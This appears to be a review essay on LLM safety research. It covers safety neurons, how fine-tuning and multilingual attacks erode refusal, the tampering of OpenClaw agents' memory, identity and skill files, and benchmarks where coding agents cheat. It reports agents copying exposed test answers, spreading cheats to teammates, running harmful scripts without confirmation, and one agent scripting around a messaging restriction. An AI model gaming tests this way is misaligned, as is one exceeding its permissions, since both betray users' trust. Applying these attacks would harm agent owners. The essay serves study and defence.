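RSN-Tune preserved a good deal of safety with almost no loss in arithmetic, while SN-Tune preserved very little safety. SN-Tune had cut Mistral's rate of harmful responses to plain requests to 0%, but training on an ordinary mathematics dataset raised it back to 72%. The starting values of 0% and 36% match the results for plain requests elsewhere in the paper, so this test apparently involved no jailbreaks, and a determined attacker would probably do better against all three versions. Zhao and colleagues say that RSN-Tune cannot bring the rate to zero because too few safety neurons lie outside the foundation set.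 That explanation is hard to reconcile with their earlier conclusion that safety neurons serve only safety.

In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026), adding a new fine-tuning method on top of SN-Tune improved both safety and GSM8K accuracy on two Llama 2 chat models. Behrouzi and colleagues instead repaired models after fine-tuning had damaged their safety. They used harmful and harmless prompts to locate groups of safety-related neurons in the original model, then retrained the same groups in ten fine-tuned versions. Average attack success fell from 53.8% to 0.8%. Repair does not require predicting which neurons a future user's data will change, but it must be repeated after each round of fine-tuning.

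### The dispute over locating safety neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already searched for safety neurons in a different way in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*. They compared each model before and after safety training and picked the feed-forward neurons whose activations, or output values, differed most while the model was writing replies. To test this choice, they ran the model without safety training and, at every step, replaced these neurons' activations with those from the safety-trained version. Doing this for about 20,000 neurons, between 3% and 6% of the feed-forward neurons, reproduced more than 90% of the safety that training had added. Replacing the activations of random neurons had no such effect. The revised version, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, appeared at NeurIPS 2025 with the same main result.

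Zhao and colleagues test whether refusal fails without certain neurons, while Chen and colleagues test whether such neurons can bring refusal to a model that lacks it. Neurons can be necessary for refusal without being enough to produce it, so the same neurons could pass the first test and fail the second. Chen and colleagues also looked only at feed-forward neurons, so they could not have found most of Zhao and colleagues' safety neurons, which were in the attention part of the model.

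Chen and colleagues also found that many of the neurons most important for safety were among the most important for helpfulness, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that some neurons serve safety alone. When they copied the activations of these shared neurons from a model trained to be helpful into one trained to be safe, the second model's replies became more helpful and less safe. Copying in the other direction made replies safer and less helpful. Multiple-choice questions and arithmetic would probably not reveal a loss of this kind of helpfulness.

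A third group tested whether the search finds the same neurons when the harmful queries change. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran Zhao and colleagues' published code with ten different sets of harmful queries. They divided the number of neurons that appeared in all ten results by the number that appeared in at least one, so 1 would mean perfect agreement. The overlap was between 0.48 and 0.62 on four models, and it fell to between 0.14 and 0.19 after they removed neurons that were also important for harmless queries.

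This is a strict measure, because a neuron drops out if it is missing from any one of the ten results. Nine of the query sets came from the same source and agreed fairly well with one another, while the set from the original paper agreed less. But the fall in agreement after the subtraction matters more than the exact numbers, because it shows that much of the agreement came from neurons that the models also use for harmless text. This is to be expected, since the rule for selecting neurons uses no harmless queries. Li and colleagues regard their result as a finding about consistency, and do not deny that the methods can work in particular settings.

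Zhang and colleagues measured the same problem more directly. They ranked attention neurons by a similar removal score and found that the neurons that mattered most for harmful prompts overlapped by more than 90% with those that mattered most for harmless ones. They then set aside the shared neurons and switched off the rest. Attack success still rose from 15.6% to 41.5% on Qwen3-8B and from 30.2% to 67.0% on Llama3.1-8B, while switching off random neurons barely changed it. The 2025 experiment lacked this comparison between harmful and harmless prompts, so this result is better evidence that some neurons have a special role in refusal. Which neurons are selected may still depend on the queries used to find them.

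The dispute matters to anyone trying to protect a model by freezing its safety neurons during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues point out that some groups report that freezing preserves safety, while another reports that it doesn't stop fine-tuning attacks. One explanation they offer for the conflict is that other neurons take over the frozen ones' function. Another is that refusal has no fixed location, in which case a developer would freeze the neurons that matter for one set of harmful queries but leave those that matter for other queries exposed.

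### Safety across languages

Safety training in English often protects a model poorly in other languages. Zhao and colleagues searched for safety neurons separately in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, and found that those of any two languages typically overlapped by less than 30%. They concluded that safety does not transfer between languages and that each language needs its own training data.

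Zhang and colleagues focused on the neurons that English shares with each of the other languages. Switching off these shared neurons raised average attack success in the other languages from 18.1% to 27.6% on Qwen3-8B and from 34.3% to 40.7% on Llama3.1-8B. Switching off random neurons made almost no difference, so even a small overlap can matter. But Zhang and colleagues overstate the damage when they call it comparable to that from switching off all of a language's safety neurons, which raised attack success by 26 and 37 points in a closely related test.

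Their training method updates only the English safety neurons, using harmful requests and refusals translated into several languages. To test for transfer, they left one language out of the training data at a time. When they left out Bengali, the attack success rate in Bengali on Llama3.1-8B still fell from 65.7% to 12.8% on one benchmark and from 72.9% to 15.2% on another. Safety can evidently transfer to a language left out of the refusal training, which counts against the stronger conclusion in the 2025 paper.

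Training on English alone was far less dependable. It cut average attack success across languages from 30.2% to 7.2% on Llama3.1-8B, but raised it from 7.8% to 42.9% on Gemma2-9B, an open model from Google. Zhao and colleagues' advice to collect refusals in more than one language is therefore better supported than their explanation for it. A developer who retrained Gemma2 on English refusals and tested it only in English could have made it much less safe in other languages without noticing.

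## Tests of working agents

A jailbroken chatbot produces harmful text, but an agent can also send emails or delete files. Shieh co-authored two papers from April 2026 that test agents as they carry out tasks. In the first, an attacker tampers with an agent's files. In the second, the agents find shortcuts to a high test score without any attacker involved. Both papers have first and last authors at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Shieh is ninth of 14 authors on the first and eighth of 11 on the second, so these papers are weaker evidence of his views than those on which he was the last author.

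### OpenClaw and its persistent state

The first paper, *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026), is about OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer. The owner sends instructions through a messaging app, and a language model such as Claude or Gemini chooses the actions. OpenClaw can change files, run programs and use the owner's email and payment accounts. According to the paper, it came out in November 2025 and had more than 330,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub about six months later.

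OpenClaw keeps a set of files between sessions, known as its persistent state, and gives them to the model at the start of each new session. It also edits these files itself as it learns about its owner. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, divide the persistent state into three parts:

- **Capability** is what the agent can do. It consists of skills, which are add-ons that contain written instructions and often scripts, or small programs.
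- **Identity** is how the agent should behave and whom it should trust. It includes the agent's rules and a profile of its owner.
- **Knowledge** is what the agent remembers, such as facts and the owner's habits.

Tampering with each part does harm in a different way. In the paper's examples, a false memory made a batch of refunds look like the owner's usual practice, and a false entry in the owner's profile made an attacker's web address look like the owner's backup site. A skill that looked useful contained a script that deleted the agent's files.

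### What tampering did

Wang and colleagues tested 12 harmful outcomes. Half were leaks of private data, such as a passport scan or medical notes, and half were actions that are hard to undo, such as cancelling customers' subscriptions. They ran 88 cases five times each on four models. Twelve cases had no tampering, and the other 76 had one part of the persistent state altered. In most cases the tampering took place in one session and the request that set off the harm came in a later one.

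The agent ran on a real computer with live connections to Gmail and the payment service Stripe. The researchers owned every account and email address involved, and Stripe was in test mode, so no real money moved. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation. The researchers checked this using outside evidence, such as whether an email had arrived. This is a much better measure than searching a reply for refusal phrases.

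The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The last two columns split the capability attacks into harmful written instructions and harmful scripts.

| Model | No tampering | Knowledge | Identity | Capability | Written skills | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 75.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7 | 83.3 | 75.4 | 71.5 | 40.0 | 98.6 |
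| GPT-5.4 | 25.0 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 35.0 | 77.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0 | 44.2 | 33.1 | 55.4 | 3.3 | 100.0 |
| *Average* | 24.6 | 74.4 | 64.3 | 68.3 | 38.3 | 93.9 |

Without tampering, the agents took the harmful action about a quarter of the time. Tampering with any one part raised the average rate to between 64% and 74%. Opus 4.6 was the most resistant, but its rate rose from 10.0% to between 33.1% and 55.4%.

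Once false memories were in the memory file, Opus 4.6 acted on 80% of them, but it acted on only 40% of false claims that the attacker made earlier in the same conversation. The model apparently gives more weight to its own notes than to what someone has just told it, although the same attacker could have written both.

The 64% to 74% rates of harm apply only when an attacker can already reach the agent. To alter its knowledge or identity, the researchers sent it messages through Telegram, the app its owner would use. For the capability attacks, they assumed that the owner had installed the harmful skill. The chance that a typical user suffers such an attack is unknown.

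### Scripts that the model does not read

Opus 4.6 acted on 3.3% of the harmful written skills, whose instructions it read and usually recognised as out of place. It ran 100% of the harmful scripts without reading them.

Refusal training cannot help in that situation, because it teaches a model how to respond to what it reads. Suppose an owner asks for a weather report, and the agent has a weather skill with a harmless description but harmful code in its script. The request looks ordinary, so the model starts the script, and the computer runs the code without the model reading anything it was trained to refuse. Retraining the model's refusals, as Shieh's group did with safety neurons, would not prevent this.

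A model can also learn to inspect a script before running it. GPT-5.4 sometimes did, which is why its rate for scripts was 77.1%. Wang and colleagues still conclude that the weakness lies in the agent's design rather than in particular models, but newer models differ from one another more than that conclusion suggests.

*APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on tasks from banking, law and consulting. In 60 of the tasks, the user, not knowing that an attacker had supplied a script, asked the agent to run it. Claude Opus 5 often inspected the script first, and attacks on it succeeded 3% to 27% of the time across the three versions of this test. Attacks on the GPT-5.6 models succeeded 97% to 100% of the time.

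GPT-6 Astra, like Opus 4.6, was very good at ignoring harmful instructions but still ran harmful code. In another 120 tasks, attackers planted instructions in the shared workspace. GPT-6 Astra read them about half the time but never carried them out. When the user asked it to run an attacker's script, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases. Yang and colleagues ran each case only once, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between Opus 5 and the GPT models is far too large to be chance.

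### Defences and their costs

Wang and colleagues tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model that tampering affected most. They added facts about risks to its memory, added safety rules to its identity files, or installed a skill with a checklist to go through before any action with serious consequences. The checklist includes whether the owner clearly requested the action and whether it can be undone.

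| Defence | No tampering | Knowledge | Identity | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Facts about risks | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Safety rules | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Checklist, installed only | 16.7% | 71.7% | 76.2% | 83.1% |
| Checklist, loaded every session | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

The checklist worked best, but only when the researchers loaded it at the start of each session. When they only installed it, the agent did not use it. Even with the checklist loaded, capability attacks succeeded 63.8% of the time. Scripts made up 14 of the 26 capability cases, and all 14 worked on Sonnet 4.5 without a defence. If the checklist stopped none of them, scripts alone would account for about 54 of the 63.8 percentage points.

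The defences also had an advantage they would lack in real use, because the facts added to memory warn about passport scans, refunds and permanently deleted emails, all of which appear in the 12 test scenarios. An attacker with a different aim might succeed more often. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often the checklist delayed legitimate work.

They did measure how a fourth defence, file protection, affected legitimate updates. It tells the agent to show its owner any lasting change to its knowledge or identity files and wait for approval before making it. Averaged over the four models, file protection cut the share of tampering attempts that the agent accepted from 87% to 5%, but it also cut the share of legitimate updates that went through from 100% to about 6%. The researchers conclude that current models cannot reliably tell harmful updates from useful ones, so protecting an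 agent's files also stops it from learning.

That may overstate the drawback. The agent was told to stop and ask, and the test apparently counted a legitimate update as blocked when it did. A real owner could approve the update. The drawback would then be frequent interruptions, and owners might start approving changes without reading them.

For scripts, Wang and colleagues recommend safeguards outside the model, such as a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which a program cannot reach the rest of the computer. This seems right, because a sandbox limits the damage whether or not the model detects a problem.

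### Problems that OpenClaw users report

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied security problems reported outside the laboratory. From more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 GitHub issues tagged as security-related, they kept 162 posts and 180 issues that described a concrete security concern. These reports contained 521 instances of weaknesses. The largest group, at 35.3%, involved access, such as agents with overly broad permissions or control panels open to the internet. Exposure of sensitive data made up 18.4%, and unsafe execution, which includes harmful skills, 11.7%.

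Many of these problems occur without an attacker. One user said OpenClaw had sent messages from their Discord and Instagram accounts without permission. Another said the agent had got stuck in a loop overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. The tampering tests would have missed both failures because they measured only whether an attacker's chosen harm took place.

The field study has the opposite limitation, since it covers only problems that people noticed, and someone whose agent quietly leaked a password may never find out. Akhond and colleagues also did not confirm that the reported weaknesses were exploitable. Their percentages reflect what users and developers complain about, not how common tampering is. Even so, users have reached much the same conclusion as Wang and colleagues about where protection should come from. Of 543 suggestions in the Reddit comments, 27%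 were about limiting what the agent can access and 17% about isolating it from the rest of the computer.

### Raising a score with the exposed answers

The second paper, *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026), is about agents that write code. A user might, for example, ask an agent to build a model that predicts house prices. The user judges progress by a test score, but the agent can open the file that contains the test answers. It can then raise the score by using those answers instead of improving the model. The researchers call this public score exploitation.

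AgentPressureBench is a set of 34 machine learning tasks adapted from competitions on the website Kaggle. Each task has a public test and a private test, and the agent can see the answers only to the public one. After each round of work, an automated user reports the public score and demands a better one, for up to 30 rounds. Thirteen agents attempted every task three times, for a total of 1,326 runs.

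The agents exploited the public score in 403 runs, or 30%, and every task had at least one such run. The paper's conclusion gives the number as 462, but 403 fits its other figures better. GPT models exploited the score in 61.0% of their runs and Claude models in 27.3%, about 388 runs in total. That leaves about 15 for DeepSeek R1 and the three Llama models, which the paper describes as rarely exploiting the score.

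In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find and identify characters in old Japanese books. It copied the exposed answers, so its program scored a perfect 1.00 on the public test but 0.00 on the private one. The GPT models copied answers this way in 94.1% of their exploitative rounds. The Claude models more often added the public answers to the training data, which also makes the public score meaningless but still produces a working model.

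### Ability and exploitation

Agents that did better on the private tests exploited the public score more often. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after thirty.

The correlation is limited evidence that ability itself leads to exploitation, because it rests on only 13 agents from four families. Much of it probably comes from the gap between the GPT and Claude models, which did well on the private tests, and the Llama and DeepSeek models, which did worse and rarely exploited anything. The GPT and Claude families had similar average ability scores, 0.62 and 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the GPT models exploited the public score more than twice as often, so differences in training may matter at least as much as ability.

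### User pressure and explicit bans

Chen and colleagues then varied the tone of the automated user. They ran each of four agents once on each of three tasks, so every row of the table is based on 12 runs. The last column gives the agents' relative performance on the private tests, where higher is better.

| Pressure | Exploited by round 5 | Mean round of first exploit | Private-test performance |
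|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25.0% | 19.67 | 0.92 |
| Medium | 58.3% | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| High | 75.0% | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| Hostile | 41.7% | 12.17 | 0.31 |

Friendly encouragement produced later exploitation and better models. (The paper's text says private performance peaked at medium pressure, but its own table shows the peak at low pressure.) Hostile messages with swearing partly reversed the trend, but the difference between high and hostile pressure is only four runs out of 12 and could easily be chance. The main experiment used high pressure by default, with demands such as "I need another meaningful jump next round!!!", so a politer user would probably have seen fewer than 403 exploitative runs.

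The wording of the task mattered even more. Under the default instructions, all 12 runs were exploitative. When the researchers described the exposed answers as part of a held-out test, meant for evaluation and not for training or tuning, 9 of the 12 runs were still exploitative. An explicit ban on using the answers for training, tuning or direct prediction reduced this to one run in 12. With so few runs, the true rate under a ban could be anywhere from close to zero to more than a third.

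The authors recommend that users include such a ban. It is easy to add, but the agent may not obey it. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports that instructions in a prompt can guide software engineering agents but do not reliably enforce limits. One developer in that study described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way around a restriction on sending messages. Keeping the answers where the agent cannot open them is safer when the user can arrange it.

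### Whether exploitation is misconduct

The default instructions told the agent to focus on improving the score "while respecting the task contract". They also said that the public test file included the answers, and did not forbid using them. The automated user asked only for a higher public score and ended the run when the score was perfect. On one view, the agents did what the user asked, and the request was at fault.

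A good reply is that the instructions also mentioned a private test, which would have no purpose if copying the public answers were acceptable. A competent engineer would understand that the user wanted a model that works on new data, and would at least mention the shortcut. But the agents had little opportunity to mention it, because they could reply only with commands in a fixed format and the instructions told them to leave out explanations. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish an agent that would deceive its user from one that would have admitted what it had done.

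The effect of the ban suggests that most of these agents were not determined to cheat. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed using the answers, reread the ban and went back to ordinary methods. The agents' default behaviour is better described as following the literal request while ignoring its obvious purpose. That is a serious fault in an agent that works without close supervision, even if it broke no rule.

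GPT-5.4 judged which rounds were exploitative, and it was also one of the 13 agents under test. It agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 197 of 214 sampled cases (92.1%), and 15 of its 17 errors were missed exploits. If it under-reported exploitation in its own runs, the effect was small, because it found exploitation in 97.1% of them. It found none in the 102 runs of Llama 3.3 70B, so it does not seem to flag innocent code often. The judging is therefore unlikely to have inflated the main result by much.

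### Cheating in teams of agents

An experiment from November 2026 removes the doubt about whether the agents broke a rule. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report any problem they could not solve as specified. In the first experiment, 7% of the agents working alone cheated anyway, close to the 8.3% that Chen and colleagues found under their ban.

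The ban was much less effective in teams. When agents could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, but the effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Claude models in general may not behave this way, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

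Emphasis on the score also led agents to cheat when they worked alone. When the instructions added that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. An explicit ban may therefore protect a user less when the rest of the instructions, or the work of other agents, suggests that only the score counts. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that the system had not yet labelled, but 82% copied one that it had already accepted.
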